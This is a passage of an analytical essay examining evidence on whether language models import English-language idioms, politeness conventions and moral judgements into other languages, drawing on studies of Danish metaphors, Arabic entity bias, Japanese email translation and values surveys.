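Biblical phrases show that translation can carry moral ideas into a language. Swedes praise someone who helps a stranger as *en barmhärtig samarit*, "a merciful Samaritan", after a parable in the Gospel of Luke. The phrase reached Swedish through Bible translation and no longer sounds foreign. It resembles the English "good Samaritan" because both come from the same parable, so a researcher who found it in a model's Swedish could not count it as English influence.

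Shared idioms are common enough to complicate any count of calques. Marmonier and colleagues note that languages may borrow an idiom, inherit it from a common ancestor, or arrive at it independently. *CLIX* (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate idioms into Spanish and German. Of the translations that judges found natural, about half were word for word (48.3% in Spanish and 56.3% in German). In most of these cases, the target language already had the same idiom (71.4% in Spanish and 93.1% in German).

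### Danish metaphors with the wrong tone

The judgment an expression conveys can shift even when every word is native. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors*, Pedersen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 to explain 150 Danish metaphors and idioms, of which 100 exist in Danish but not in English and 50 exist in both. They asked about each one in Danish and in English, with and without an example sentence, and experts graded all 1,200 explanations from 1 (completely wrong) to 4 (correct and complete).

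Both models did much better on the shared metaphors. They also did much better when given an example sentence, so questions about isolated words overstate how often a chatbot would go wrong in conversation. The researchers classified near matches as specific to Danish, such as *studehandel* ("ox trading"), a political bargain that English speakers would call horse trading. These should be easier for a model that relies on English, so including them probably narrowed the gap between the shared and Danish-specific metaphors.

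The models often missed an expression's negative tone. In Danish, *hele huset sejler* ("the whole house is sailing") means the house is a complete mess, but ChatGPT explained *sejle* as steering through life's difficulties with confidence. Both models also interpreted *højpandet* ("with a high brow") too positively. The word describes someone who is knowledgeable in an arrogant way, and Pedersen and colleagues connect it with the Law of Jante, a Danish and Norwegian norm that nobody should think themselves better than others.

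This is the best example so far of a norm at stake, but the evidence that English is responsible is indirect. Pedersen and colleagues infer it from the gap between the two groups and from the content of the wrong answers. Some of those answers fit English influence well. ChatGPT explained *mursten* ("brick"), which Danes use for a big, heavy book, partly as something fundamental, like the English "cornerstone". "Highbrow" is a close English counterpart of *højpandet* and need not be an insult. But the explanation of *sejle* could be a guess from the literal meaning, which a model might make in any language. And English does not explain why Llama misread *fis* ("fart") as *fisk* ("fish") in an idiom for being crazy and invented a story about a fish swimming around in a cap.

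The positive tone might also come from chatbots' general tendency to be upbeat. Asking the same models about insulting English metaphors would show whether they soften those too. Researchers could also test Danish metaphors that German shares and English doesn't. If the models explained these as badly as the purely Danish ones, that would be consistent with a dependence on English in particular. *DAMETA*, by Schneidermann, Nimb and colleagues, presents a later, larger Danish test of 900 sentences. Each sentence has one correct paraphrase and three wrong ones, including one that contradicts the meaning, so researchers can count reversals like the one with *sejle*.

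Explaining a metaphor is also a different task from using one. A model that misunderstands *højpandet* might never write the word. Its answers would then contain less of this Danish disapproval, but no calque.

### Names, foods and holidays

Models translate holiday and cultural references better than idioms. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on translating five English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language scored selected phrases from 0 to 3. Holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts such as "zero-waste" 2.19, compared with 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. The test included only four each of idioms, puns and holiday references, so a few difficult phrases could have lowered an average considerably.

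A high score does not indicate whether a model kept a cultural reference, such as a foreign holiday, or replaced it with a local one. In a 2025 pilot with the same title, *Be My Cheese?*, one model turned "Singles Day" into "Pepero Day" for Korean readers, which evaluators considered a success. The substitution changes which country's holidays the text assumes, whereas a clear translation of the name would not, though both may read as natural Korean.

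Free writing is better evidence than translation of what a model treats as normal, because the model chooses its own references instead of having to handle those in a source text, such as a holiday. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous and colleagues, 2024) found that models writing in Arabic often favored Western names and foods where only Arab ones made sense. Naous and Xu (2025) investigated why in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*. They collected 58,086 Arab and Western entities, including people's names, places, foods and sports clubs, in both Arabic and English, along with 367 passages in which the entities could occur.

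In one test, a model had to extract the entity from a passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by Llama 3.3 70B for six of the categories.

| Category | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
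| Foods | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

In Arabic, the model recognized Western places and women's names about 14 to 15 points more often than Arab ones, but these gaps almost vanished in English.

The other test is closer to free writing. Naous and Xu took passages in which only an Arab entity made sense, left a blank, and compared the probabilities of Arab and Western entities in it. For each Arab entity *a*:

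bias score(*a*) = comparisons in which the Western entity is more probable than *a* / all comparisons

If 20 of 50 Western dishes were more probable than an Arab dish in one passage, the score for that passage would be 40%. A model that fully adapted to the setting would score close to 0%. Scores were lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, falling to between 15% and 30% for names and places, but models did poorly on food and drink in both languages.

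The Western preference is weaker when the model works in English, which suggests that part of the problem lies in how models process Arabic. If English-language culture produced the preference, one would expect it to be at least as strong in English.

Many Arab names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no other meaning. On frequent Arab place names, the largest models barely reached 70% accuracy when the name was ambiguous, while most models reached nearly 90% when it was not. Words from other languages that use the same script cause similar trouble. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is also the Persian word for "weight". Tokenization, which splits text into the units a model processes, adds to the difficulty because it tends to make a frequent word a single token, so the model receives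 the same input for the town and the everyday word. Accuracy was lowest for single-token names.

Naous and Xu therefore speak of a "perceived" bias towards Western entities. Their explanation works best for recognition, where an ambiguous word can mislead the model. It does less to explain why models favor Western food and drink in English passages, where makloube has only one meaning, so models may really have a Western default there. The explanation probably also applies less to Swedish, which capitalizes names, than to Arabic, whose script has no capital letters.

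### Translated labels and translated tests

Developers also translate datasets in which each text has a label, such as "severely depressed", and assume that the label still applies. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with English tweets about depression and tweets containing irony. Six systems translated the tweets into Bengali and Greek. Three language models then labeled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers resolved ties and checked a sample.

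In plain translations, 78–89% of the "severely depressed" labels stayed the same, but only 40–62% of the labels for milder or no depression did. In product reviews, which the researchers considered culturally neutral, about 90% or more of the positive and negative labels stayed the same. The researchers conclude that labels change mainly where culture matters.

The size of the shift is doubtful because the new labels came from different judges than the old ones, and judges can disagree even when nothing has been translated. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), four annotators relabeled 100 untranslated English examples from a test of logical relations between sentences and agreed with the original labels in only 71% of cases on average. If the three language models also labeled the English tweets for depression, comparing their labels with the old ones would provide the same kind of baseline.

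Comparing the languages also gives little support to a cultural explanation for the depression tweets. Kabir and colleagues chose Greek as culturally close to the English-speaking world and Bengali as distant, yet the agreement between old and new labels was almost identical for the two languages. Agreement on irony was higher for Greek, but by only 0.039 on a correlation scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

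Their individual examples are more convincing. One tweet contained the phrase "I'm not a Lohan anymore", an allusion to the actress Lindsay Lohan's public troubles. The translations kept the name, so a reader who doesn't know her story can't tell what the writer has overcome. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to translate from the perspective of a local person. Some of the results sounded more natural but conveyed the severity of the original less accurately: "I feel uneasy" became "this is driving me crazy", and "suicide" became "dark thoughts".

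Translated tests import content from their English-language sources. MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compiled from English sources, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators examined 50 questions from each subject and judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and most of these required knowledge of the United States. Of the questions tagged with a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

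A question about American law affects which models look good, even though it does not assume that the reader is American. A developer who compares two Swahili models on the translated test will favor the one that knows more about the United States. The Moral Scenarios subject goes further because its instructions specify judgements by "moral standards in the US". Even a flawless Swahili translation would therefore carry over an Anglophone norm by rewarding American moral judgements.

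It is less certain how much such questions distort comparisons between models. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language. An average of 5.7 ranks changed from the whole-sample ranking when they used only the culturally sensitive questions, and 3.4 when they used only the others. But the other questions make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so some models may simply be better at those subjects.

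A test that native speakers write from scratch avoids the imported content. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites DaKultur, a Danish study that found automatically translated data inadequate for judging a model's awareness of Danish culture.

Idioms and references therefore give the third premise only limited support. English phrases and references enter other languages through translation, and a few, like the silver spoon, carry a value judgment. But the clearest cases of a norm at risk, the misread *højpandet* and the American moral questions, do not depend on unnatural phrasing. Often the effect is a loss of local content, as when tuning on translated conversations weakened models' knowledge of Swedish idioms. Leaving out the unplucked goose makes an answer a little less Swedish but does not necessarily make its advice more American.

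## Politeness, directness and forms of address

Readers can find an answer odd because it greets, advises or refuses in a way they don't expect, even when its grammar is correct and it contains no copied idioms or foreign holidays. For example, an e-mail in grammatically correct Japanese that opens with a supervisor's first name breaks a convention of Japanese offices.

### House's cultural filter

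Translators have long had to decide how far to adapt such conventions. The linguist Juliane House distinguishes overt from covert translation. Readers of an overt translation, such as a German version of a speech Churchill gave to the British, know that the text comes from another society and observe it from outside. A covert translation, such as a software manual, has to work as if it were written for its new readers, so the translator applies what House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to those readers' conventions and expectations.

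Foreign conventions are therefore sometimes appropriate. Characters in an American novel should still behave like Americans in the Icelandic translation. But a chatbot answering an Icelander's question has no foreign author to represent, so it makes sense to judge its answer by the standard of a covert translation.

A translator needs to know which conventions differ. House's *Covert Translation, Language Contact, Variation and Change* (2006) summarizes her comparisons of English and German speakers along four dimensions.

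| Dimension | English tendency | German tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Indirect | Direct |
| Orientation | Towards the people addressed | Towards the content |
| Explicitness | Leaving things for the reader to infer | Spelling things out |
| Wording | Set phrases | Phrases made up for the occasion |

Her example of orientation is a 1998 article on HIV in *Scientific American*. The English opening asks readers to suppose that they are a doctor in an emergency room and that a patient tells them she was raped two hours earlier. In the German version, a patient in a hospital emergency room reports this, and the text then asks whether "the doctor" can do anything. A more literal opening, such as *Angenommen, Sie sind Arzt in einer Notaufnahme*, would have been flawless German but would have kept the English habit of drawing the reader into the scene. It would also have forced the translator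 to choose between the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*, which English "you" does not require.

To illustrate explicitness, House cites an article that mentions the "humoral arm" of the immune system. The German version adds that *humor* is Latin for "liquid". According to House, this addition suits German readers' expectations, but a researcher counting explicitation would record it as a mark of translation, so adapting a text to its readers can make it look more translated.

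The German translations of business texts that House examined were also less enthusiastic in tone than the English originals. For example, one company's vision statement included the phrase "unrelentingly high expectations", and the translator left out "unrelentingly".

In *Sugar-coated and dishonest or overly assertive and rude?*, Franklin (2021) recalls telling a German colleague and friend that there was a train at 10.35. The colleague replied, "You're wrong." Franklin, who is English, found this directness a bit much, even after about 15 years in Germany.

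House warns that these are tendencies on a continuum and that they change over time. She later studied whether German writing was moving towards English conventions. She also advises translators to assume that two cultures are compatible unless research shows otherwise, because a filter based on guesswork can distort the original.

### Requests and cultural scripts

Anna Wierzbicka, a linguist and native speaker of Polish, argues in *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts* (1985) that English restricts the imperative much more than Polish does and often uses questions and conditionals instead. A Pole can use an imperative to ask a relative for the milk without sounding impolite, because the speaker presumes that the relative is available and willing to help. English speakers would more often ask "Could you pass the milk?" Wierzbicka argues that other scholars were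 wrong to attribute such English habits to universal principles of politeness.

She and her colleagues describe these conventions as cultural scripts, short statements of what people in a community commonly consider good or bad ways to act and speak. Goddard explains in *Ethnopragmatics* that the scripts rely mostly on about sixty basic words, such as "want", "good" and "because", that are thought to have equivalents in every language. Terms like "polite" and "direct" lack such equivalents, so using them risks judging other societies by English concepts.

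In one Anglo script, it is good if people can think "I am doing this because I want to do it". In a more specific script, speakers should not tell someone "I want you to do it" as if that settled the matter. "Could you pass the milk?" fits both because it formally leaves the decision to the other person. If a model wrote a Polish family scene in which everyone asked *Czy mógłbyś podać mi mleko?* ("Could you pass me the milk?"), the dialogue would be grammatical but might make the family sound distant.

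Other scripts concern forms of address. Goddard cites one, shared by many West African languages, under which speakers do not address adults by name. A chatbot that greeted adult users by name would break this convention in those languages, however fluent it was.

The main objection is that such scripts stereotype speakers. No society is uniform, and people in Glasgow, Texas and Lagos all speak English. In *English*, Wierzbicka (2006) acknowledges that speaking of "Anglo culture" can draw accusations of essentialism, the view that a culture has a fixed nature that all its members share. She limits her claims to countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia, and replies that people who live in two languages are acutely aware of the differences. She adds that immigrants need to learn these conventions to get on, so denying that the conventions exist does not help them. Goddard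 replies that a script describes what people are familiar with, even if they reject it. Griffith University's *What are cultural scripts?* likewise describes scripts as rules for interpreting behavior that do not determine what anyone does.

These replies answer the objection that the scripts stereotype individuals, but they make the scripts harder to test, because a speaker who ignores a script does not count as evidence against it. A better test is whether most people in a community notice when someone breaks a script.

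English speakers also differ among themselves. Goddard reports that Singapore English has no script for personal autonomy like the Anglo one and that its speakers handle requests very differently. *Making suggestions* (2011), a post on the linguist's blog Separated by Common Language, cites Flöck's finding that Americans use "Why don't you...?" for suggestions more than the British, who more often use "should" and "shall". A convention carried from English text into another language may therefore be specifically American.

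### "Why don't you go get some sleep?"

This sentence from the subtitles collected by Kunz and colleagues shows how translation can change a suggestion. In the film, the speaker says it caringly to someone who should go to bed.

| Version | Swedish | Literal meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | *Gå och lägg dig.* | "Go to sleep." | Closer to an order |
| GPT-5 | *Varför går du inte och sover lite?* | "For what reason are you not going to sleep a little?" | Questioning |
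| Idiomatic alternative | *Ska inte du gå och försöka sova lite?* | "Shouldn't you go and try sleeping a little?" | Caring |

English speakers rarely take "Why don't you" literally, because it is a set phrase for making suggestions. Swedish doesn't use *varför går du inte* this way, so GPT-5's version becomes a real question and may sound like a reproach.

The idiomatic version is also a negative question, so Swedes and Americans can both phrase this kind of advice as a question, but they use different phrases to signal a suggestion. Ibsen found that Danish speakers offering to take someone's luggage mostly asked a similar question, such as *Skal jeg ikke lige smide den med på min vogn?* (roughly "Shouldn't I just throw it on my trolley?"), while Russian speakers overwhelmingly used an imperative. When a model phrases such an offer as a question, that might therefore be evidence of English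 influence in Russian, but not in Danish.

Swedes can also express care with an imperative. For the subtitle "You take rest", said to an exhausted person, Kunz and colleagues recommend *Ta och vila*, roughly "take some rest". GPT-5's translation, *Du ska vila dig* ("you should rest" or "you will rest"), came across as more aggressive than caring.

The "Why don't you" sentence is thus a calque that does not carry over the English convention, so it sounds less considerate in Swedish than in English. That could change if Swedes met the phrase often enough to recognize it as a suggestion. To find out whether models use it when they write freely, researchers could ask them for advice in Swedish, count how often the answers use *varför ... inte* to make a suggestion, and compare that rate with the rate in advice that Swedes wrote before chatbots existed.

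### Measuring politeness across languages

*Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured whether translations keep the politeness, intimacy and formality of the original. It used messages between Wikipedia editors, social media posts and Yahoo Answers, which native speakers had rated for style in each language.

1. For each style and language, they trained a model on the native speakers' ratings to score new text from 0 to 1. On the politeness scale, "This has already been debated to death" has a rating of 0.024 in English, and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" has 0.465.
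2. They had several systems, including Google Translate and GPT-4, translate the texts between the languages.
3. They scored each original with the model for its language and each translation with the model for the target language.
4. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores:

style alignment = *r*(scores of the originals, scores of the translations)

A value of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The best system, Google Translate, averaged 0.58.

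Politeness scores can correlate highly between originals and translations even when the style changes. If three originals score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and their translations score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the rudest message has become almost neutral. Havaldar and colleagues therefore also compared how widely the scores varied. The standard deviation of politeness was 0.23 in native Spanish but 0.17 in Spanish translated from English. It was 0.20 in native Japanese and 0.09 in translations, and 0.20 in native Chinese and 0.13 in translations. Very rude and very polite messages were rare in the translations.

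Some of this narrowing may come from the scoring, because a model tends to give middling scores when its predictions are uncertain, and translations differ from the native text it was trained on. The English messages may also have been less extreme to begin with. If the drift to neutrality is real, it does not amount to importing English manners, because translation would weaken an American's enthusiasm as well as an American's rudeness.

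Havaldar and colleagues report that alignment was worst in translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, which they class as non-Western. The table shows their results for GPT-4 with a simple instruction to translate. A dash means the dataset did not include the language.

| Translation into | Politeness | Intimacy | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.62 | – |
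| French | – | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Italian | – | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | – | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Japanese | 0.39 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.28 | – |

The results are more mixed than that summary suggests. GPT-4 did poorly on politeness in Japanese and on intimacy in Chinese and Portuguese. But it preserved politeness about as well in Chinese as in Spanish, and formality better in Portuguese than in French.

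GPT-4 could evidently produce more appropriate Japanese than it did by default. When the researchers told it to preserve the style, its score for Japanese politeness rose from 0.39 to 0.55. When they also gave it five examples by native speakers, chosen to match the style of the message, the score reached 0.70. Bilingual judges preferred the translations made with examples to those made with the style instruction alone in 61% of cases for politeness and 63% for formality.

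Developers might not notice the problem. Scores from two standard programs for rating translation quality agreed well with each other but had no reliable positive relationship with style alignment.

### American e-mails to a Japanese supervisor

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, examined one situation in more detail. Americans employed at a large technology company wrote five fictional e-mails from an employee to a supervisor: a request for more time, a refusal to attend an event after hours, a disagreement about a deadline, an apology for sending wrong data, and a thank-you note. GPT-4.5 translated each into Japanese under three prompts:

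- The plain prompt asked only for a translation.
- The audience prompt cast the model as an experienced business translator, specified that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite tone that followed Japanese norms.
- The etiquette prompt added an explanation of those norms, such as addressing superiors by surname and job title and avoiding direct refusals.

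A Japanese research assistant, trained by the lead author, coded the e-mails with a scheme by House and Dániel Kádár. Then 50 native speakers, who did not see the English, rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7. The table shows selected counts across the five e-mails, followed by the average ratings.

| | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Etiquette prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
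| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrasing centered on the sender ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Appropriateness | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | – | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 dropped the English "I", as Japanese writers normally do, but it kept all the first names and only added a respectful suffix, which doesn't follow Japanese office convention. With more detailed prompts, it corrected the names and left out phrases thanking supervisors in advance for agreeing, which the coders considered too assertive. The level of directness showed no clear trend.

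Readers found the translations from both detailed prompts significantly more appropriate than the plain ones, but only the etiquette prompt made them significantly more willing to comply. The gains were small, at most 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, and the plain translations already scored well above the midpoint. Readers may have been tolerant, or first names may matter less to them than the etiquette suggests. Ratings of e-mails written by Japanese employees would have shown how much room for improvement remained.

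The etiquette prompt also changed the content of one e-mail. In the English request for more time, the employee explains that a colleague had not yet updated a dashboard. In the Japanese version, the model adds *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly", which makes the employee admit to a fault that the original does not mention. A Japanese script described by Griffith University calls for expressing regret whenever one's actions inconvenience someone, but it does not require an admission of wrongdoing. House's advice about filters is meant to prevent this kind of distortion.

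Neither Tenzer and colleagues nor Havaldar and colleagues tested text that models write directly, and both studied only large languages. A translation can carry over a first name from its source, but a model composing its own e-mail has to choose a form of address. Researchers could ask models to write the same five kinds of e-mail from scratch in Icelandic or Swahili and compare them with e-mails by native speakers. Tenzer and colleagues expect that naming the audience alone would help less in languages with little training data, because the model would have learned less about their conventions.

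### English conventions or assistant training?

Chatbots often praise the question, sound cheerful and address the user like a friend. This could be an American convention. Goddard describes a script, proposed by Wierzbicka, in which Americans consider it good to appear in good spirits, and he cites the frequent use of "great" as an example. But the tone could also come from training the model as an assistant. If judges in preference training reward cheerful answers, the model may become more effusive than Americans are, and it would sound odd in English too.

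Comparing models before and after such training would help separate these explanations. Kunz and colleagues compared eight models before and after instruction tuning, but they tested only wording, not cheerfulness. After tuning, six of the eight chose the human version of the subtitles over OPUS-MT's more often, but six chose the idiomatic sentence less often on the pairs taken from Katourgi's book. These mixed results do not show that tuning consistently makes the models' Swedish more like English.

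Directness can also help distinguish the influence of English from a general assistant manner. English speakers are indirect by German standards and direct by Japanese ones, so models that carried over English conventions should be too indirect in German and too direct in Japanese. A general assistant manner would more likely shift both languages in the same direction.

Comparing praise requires human and model text in both languages. If English-speaking advisers opened 10% of their replies with praise and Swedish advisers 2%, a model that did so in 10% of its Swedish replies would match the English convention. A model that did so in 40% of its replies in both languages would match neither group.

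Both explanations could be true, because English-speaking judges may reward the manners they are used to. The tone would then be partly Anglophone even though it did not come from translated text.

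## Moral judgements and moral vocabulary

The most serious version of the third premise concerns morality. If it is right, a model that produces Polish or Swahili by way of English will also apply English moral concepts, or reach verdicts usual in English-speaking societies, even when Polish or Swahili speakers would judge differently.

### The word "fair"

Wierzbicka argues that several everyday English moral words have no exact equivalent in other European languages. Her main example is "fair", which occurred 101 times per million words in a collection of spoken British English, compared with 33 for "just".

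She breaks the meaning of "That's not fair" down into simple statements, which amount to the following:

1. People who do things together know that they may act in some ways and not in others.
2. The forbidden actions are those that would be bad for the other people involved.
3. This person did something forbidden.
4. Anyone who knew about it would agree, so the others are entitled to object.

Calling something "fair" implies that people cooperate voluntarily under rules that bind all of them. In Wierzbicka's analysis, a king in a traditional society can be called just but hardly fair, because he doesn't do things together with his subjects, while a teacher can be called fair but not just. Fairness also doesn't require equal shares. The father of an only child can be "strict but fair" if he keeps to his own rule about homework before television.

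In Polish, *sprawiedliwy* ("just") can describe a teacher as well as a king, so a translation from English loses the distinction between "fair" and "just". French *raisonnable* looks like "reasonable" but, according to Wierzbicka, doesn't suggest moderation and willingness to compromise. A French speaker can say that a woman should be more *raisonnable* at her age, meaning she should have more sense.

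Wierzbicka also writes that French cannot use *raisonnable* for "reasonable doubt", but Canadian courts use *hors de tout doute raisonnable*, a calque of "beyond a reasonable doubt". A calque can evidently bring a legal standard into another language, although in this case a state with a common-law tradition supported it.

### Translating "fair"

A translator can borrow the English word "fairness", use the nearest native word, or paraphrase. The philosopher John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness" makes the choice unusually hard. German has borrowed the English noun, giving *Gerechtigkeit als Fairness*. In Swedish, "That's not fair!" is *Det är inte rättvist!*, but the related noun *rättvisa* already means "justice", so using it for both words would produce "justice as justice".

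A Swedish reader, commenting on the linguist Mark Liberman's Language Log post *No word for fair?* (2009), describes two translations of Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness". One early translation had *rättvisa som rent spel* ("justice as clean play"). The Swedish edition of *A Theory of Justice* has *rättvisa som skälighet*, where *skälighet* means reasonableness, for example of a price. Another Swedish reader disagreed that there was a problem and considered *rättvis* an exact match for "fair".

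These choices affect how English norms are imported. The German loanword carries the English concept and is recognisably English. *Rättvist* and *sprawiedliwy* have broader local meanings, so translating with native words tends to dilute what is distinctively English. A researcher counting moral words in a model's Swedish would find nothing foreign about *rättvist*, even in an answer that treated a family inheritance as a matter of rules among equals.

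### Concepts without a word

The obvious objection to Wierzbicka is that people can have a concept without a single word for it. Liberman quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who points out that English has no word of its own for *Schadenfreude*, but this doesn't lead anyone to conclude that Americans don't enjoy other people's failures.

Surowiecki also cites the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Players in many countries turn down low offers, which suggests that they object to unfair treatment whatever their language calls it.

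The economist Bart Wilson, who had started the debate by citing Wierzbicka, replied that average offers range from 26% to 48% of the sum across cultures. But he reported that changing the rules of the experiment within the United States moves the average between 28% and 44%. Since the rules alone produce almost as much variation, the differences between cultures are weak evidence for an effect of language, and Liberman knew of no convincing evidence for one.

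The objection refutes the claim that only English speakers care about fairness, but it is weaker against Wierzbicka's own position, which Liberman considers compatible with some sense of fairness in all social mammals. On that reading, cultures differ in how they interpret fairness and how much prominence they give it. The difference in prominence is the one that matters for a model's answers. A Polish reader can easily follow an argument about rules that bind everyone equally, but might have expected the answer to start with what a son owes his mother.

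### Thirteen survey questions in local languages

Moral judgements are easier to compare than moral concepts, because surveys record what people in many countries think. Earlier studies, including one by Jin and colleagues (2024) that posed trolley problems in many languages, showed that a model's moral answers can change with the language of the question. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) examined whether such changes match the differences between populations.

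They used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two large international surveys. Each question names an action, such as divorce or taking a bribe, and asks whether it can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The procedure had four steps:

1. They collected the official questionnaires in every language that interviewers had used in each country.
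2. They put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ten times per language and averaged the answers.
3. For countries with several languages, they weighted these averages by each language's share of the interviews.
4. They compared the results with the average answers of the country's people.

They also measured how far apart countries are from one another, first in the survey and then in the model's answers:

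distance(*A*, *B*) = √(average over all questions of (score of *A* − score of *B*)²)

change = distance in the survey − distance in the model's answers

Suppose there are two questions. People in country *A* average 9 and 2, and people in country *B* average 3 and 2, so the distance between the countries is √((36 + 0)/2), or 4.2. If the model answers 8 and 1 in the language of *A* and 6 and 1 in the language of *B*, the distance between its answers is √((4 + 0)/2), or 1.4. The model's answers in the two languages are therefore closer together than the two countries' answers, by 2.8.

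GPT-4o-mini's answers varied considerably between languages, but not by language family. They matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western countries and much of the rest of the world shrank, while differences within the Western and non-Western groups tended to grow slightly.

Part of this convergence follows from the method. The model has one set of answers per language, so Mexico and Argentina receive identical scores. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English and 14% in Swahili, so Kenya's model score can differ from Britain's by only 14% of the gap between the model's Swahili and English answers, however much Kenyans and Britons disagree. The same problem affects Nigeria, where 55% of the interviews were in English. Countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, whose interviews used a language that no Western country shares,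 would be a cleaner test.

### Four moral domains

Vicario and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by where the model departed from public opinion. The direction of the departure was not the same in every group.

| Domain | Actions | Model compared with the public | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-civic behavior | Claiming benefits wrongly, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Much stricter in most countries | Almost disappear |
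| Personal and bioethical | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to opinion in Western countries, probably more accepting elsewhere | Shrink towards the Western range |
| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | Mixed in Western countries, possibly more accepting elsewhere | Largely remain |
| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting | Grow |

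The second row includes "probably" because the paper contradicts itself. Vicario and colleagues define a deviation as the public's score minus the model's, so a negative number should mean that the model is more accepting than the public. They interpret negative numbers this way for public order. For personal and bioethical questions, they report mostly negative deviations outside the West but describe the model as more restrictive than the local population.

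Their discussion supports the opposite direction. In it, they place the model's answers in the Western range and note that Western publics accept these actions more than others do, so the model would be more accepting than the public elsewhere. On public order, they describe a consistent shift towards acceptance outside the West in the results section but report no strong distortion in the discussion, so that domain provides little reliable evidence.

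Only the model's answers on personal and bioethical questions look like imported values. The model is stricter about taxes and bribes than the public in almost every country, so no country's opinion explains those answers. Acceptance of political violence is low in every country surveyed, so the model's higher acceptance scores do not come from an Anglophone norm either.

Opinion in other Western countries can also differ from Anglophone opinion. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) reports that about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with almost 40% of Americans. A model that accepts abortion when asked in Swahili may therefore be closer to Danish opinion than to American opinion. GPT-4o-mini is a single small model from 2024, so other models may behave differently.

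### Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese

Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that handle a language better also reflect its speakers' values better. They avoided asking for the model's own opinion. Instead, they told it to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write their responses. The prompts did not mention a country, so the language was the only clue. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, then labelled each imagined response as for, against or neither:

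share in favor = responses for / (responses for + responses against)

If seven responses are for, one is against and two are neither, the share in favour is 7/8, or 87.5%, because the last two are excluded. The researchers correlated these shares with those in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They tested nine models from Google's Gemma, the research institute AI2's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT series, and used scores on standard tests to measure language ability. The table shows how cultural fit changed as language ability increased within each model family. "No clear link" means the result was not statistically significant.

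| Models | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| OLMo | Better | Better | No clear link | No clear link |
| OpenAI | No clear link | No clear link | Worse | Worse |

Better language ability did not reliably lead to better cultural fit. However, the comparison included only a few models from each family, and they differ in more than their command of Danish or Portuguese.

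Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the answers were closer to American values than to local ones. All nine models leaned towards American values in English and Portuguese, but only one did in Danish and none did in Dutch. They suggest that a language spoken mainly in one country gives a model more uniform opinions to learn from. If so, a model trained mostly on English can still learn Danish values from Danish text.

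But an earlier version of the paper reported almost the reverse. Of the six models it covered, five leaned towards the United States in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The later version added the OLMo models and replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge of the responses, among other changes. Because the result depends so much on the method, we can conclude little from it about Danish or Dutch.

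One reason for the instability is that the populations mostly agree. Most correlations between the surveyed countries' opinions were between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that matches Denmark well will also match the United States fairly well, and a small change in measurement can reverse which country it matches better. The models were also less consistent than people. When the researchers repeated a topic, a model's new answers agreed less with its old ones than two random samples of survey respondents agreed with each other.

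### Newer models and Romansh

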